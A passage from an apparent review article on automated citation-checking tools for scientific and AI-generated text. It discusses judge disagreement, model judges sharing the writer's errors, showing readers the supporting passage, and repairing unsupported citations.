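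Evidence in tables and figures is also poorly covered. Schreieder and colleagues found that 96% of the studies in their survey dealt with citing text, while few dealt with tables or images. The system built by He and colleagues divides a paper into sentences, which doesn't suit tables, because a number in a table can't be interpreted without its row and column headings. If Hale and Brandt had reported survival only in a graph, a program that reads only text could not have found the contradiction.

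### Judges that disagree

Partial support is the hardest verdict to agree on. RefVerifier scores 72% on Citation-Integrity when "partially supported" counts as support, but the same answers score 32% when it counts as "not enough information". When 11 experienced reviewers tried the tool, several complained that it chose "partially supported" because of small differences in terminology. One would have changed about a third of those verdicts to "supported".

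Experts also disagree. In seven of the medical studies that Baethge and Jergas reviewed, the average kappa between raters was 0.73, close to the 0.75 in He and colleagues' study. Untrained judges do worse. Kryściński and colleagues gave up on online workers because their labels were too unreliable, and cite earlier work that needed 12 workers per sentence to reach a kappa of 0.75. When people disagree this much, a difference of a few points between two checkers may mean little.

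A model judge can also share the mistakes of the model that wrote the sentence. If both learned from their training text that metformin lengthens life, the judge may read an ambiguous passage the same way the writer did. Zubeldia and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the majority verdict of judges from three companies, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Goo and colleagues note that a vote among unreliable checkers still has no link to the truth, and they recommend testing any checker against human labels.

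Even a perfect checker would show only that the source supports the sentence, and the source itself may be wrong. Goo and colleagues confirmed that these are separate questions. They used their checker to predict whether medical studies had reached a positive or negative conclusion, and its agreement with the right answers was close to chance (kappa of 0.02).

### Showing the reader the passage

Because no verdict is fully reliable, several tools also show the evidence. In RefVerifier, a reviewer who clicks on a citing sentence sees the verdict, the explanation and the passages it is based on, and can open the cited paper at the right place. For the mouse study, the reader would see "Median survival was 27 months in both groups" next to the claim of longer lives, and could spot the error in seconds. A 2019 version of FactCC also marked the supporting passage, and human judges found this helpful.

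Few systems quote the passage that supports a sentence. In Schreieder and colleagues' survey, 13% of the papers worked on quoting sources, and 43% cited whole documents, which leaves the reader to find the passage. A quoted passage can also mislead if it comes from an introduction that describes someone else's work, so the reader needs the surrounding text too. The quotation should be copied by a program or checked against the paper, as in He and colleagues' system, because a language model may alter it.

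Readers are unlikely to find unsupported citations without such help. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found that doctors' satisfaction with a model's answers did not correlate with the quality of its citations. By contrast, most of the reviewers who tried RefVerifier would recheck a verdict of "not supported", and few would accept "supported" without looking at the evidence.

When a checker flags a citation, the author can correct the sentence, find a better source or delete the claim. Goo and colleagues' program automatically tries to find a better source. It searches the other papers the agent retrieved and changes the reference if the checker finds that one of them supports the sentence. In a test where a supporting passage was always available, a simple keyword search ranked it first 69% of the time. But in the agents' real answers, most sentences that deserved a flag had no support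 in any of the retrieved papers. The program marks these as unverified and leaves the decision to a person.
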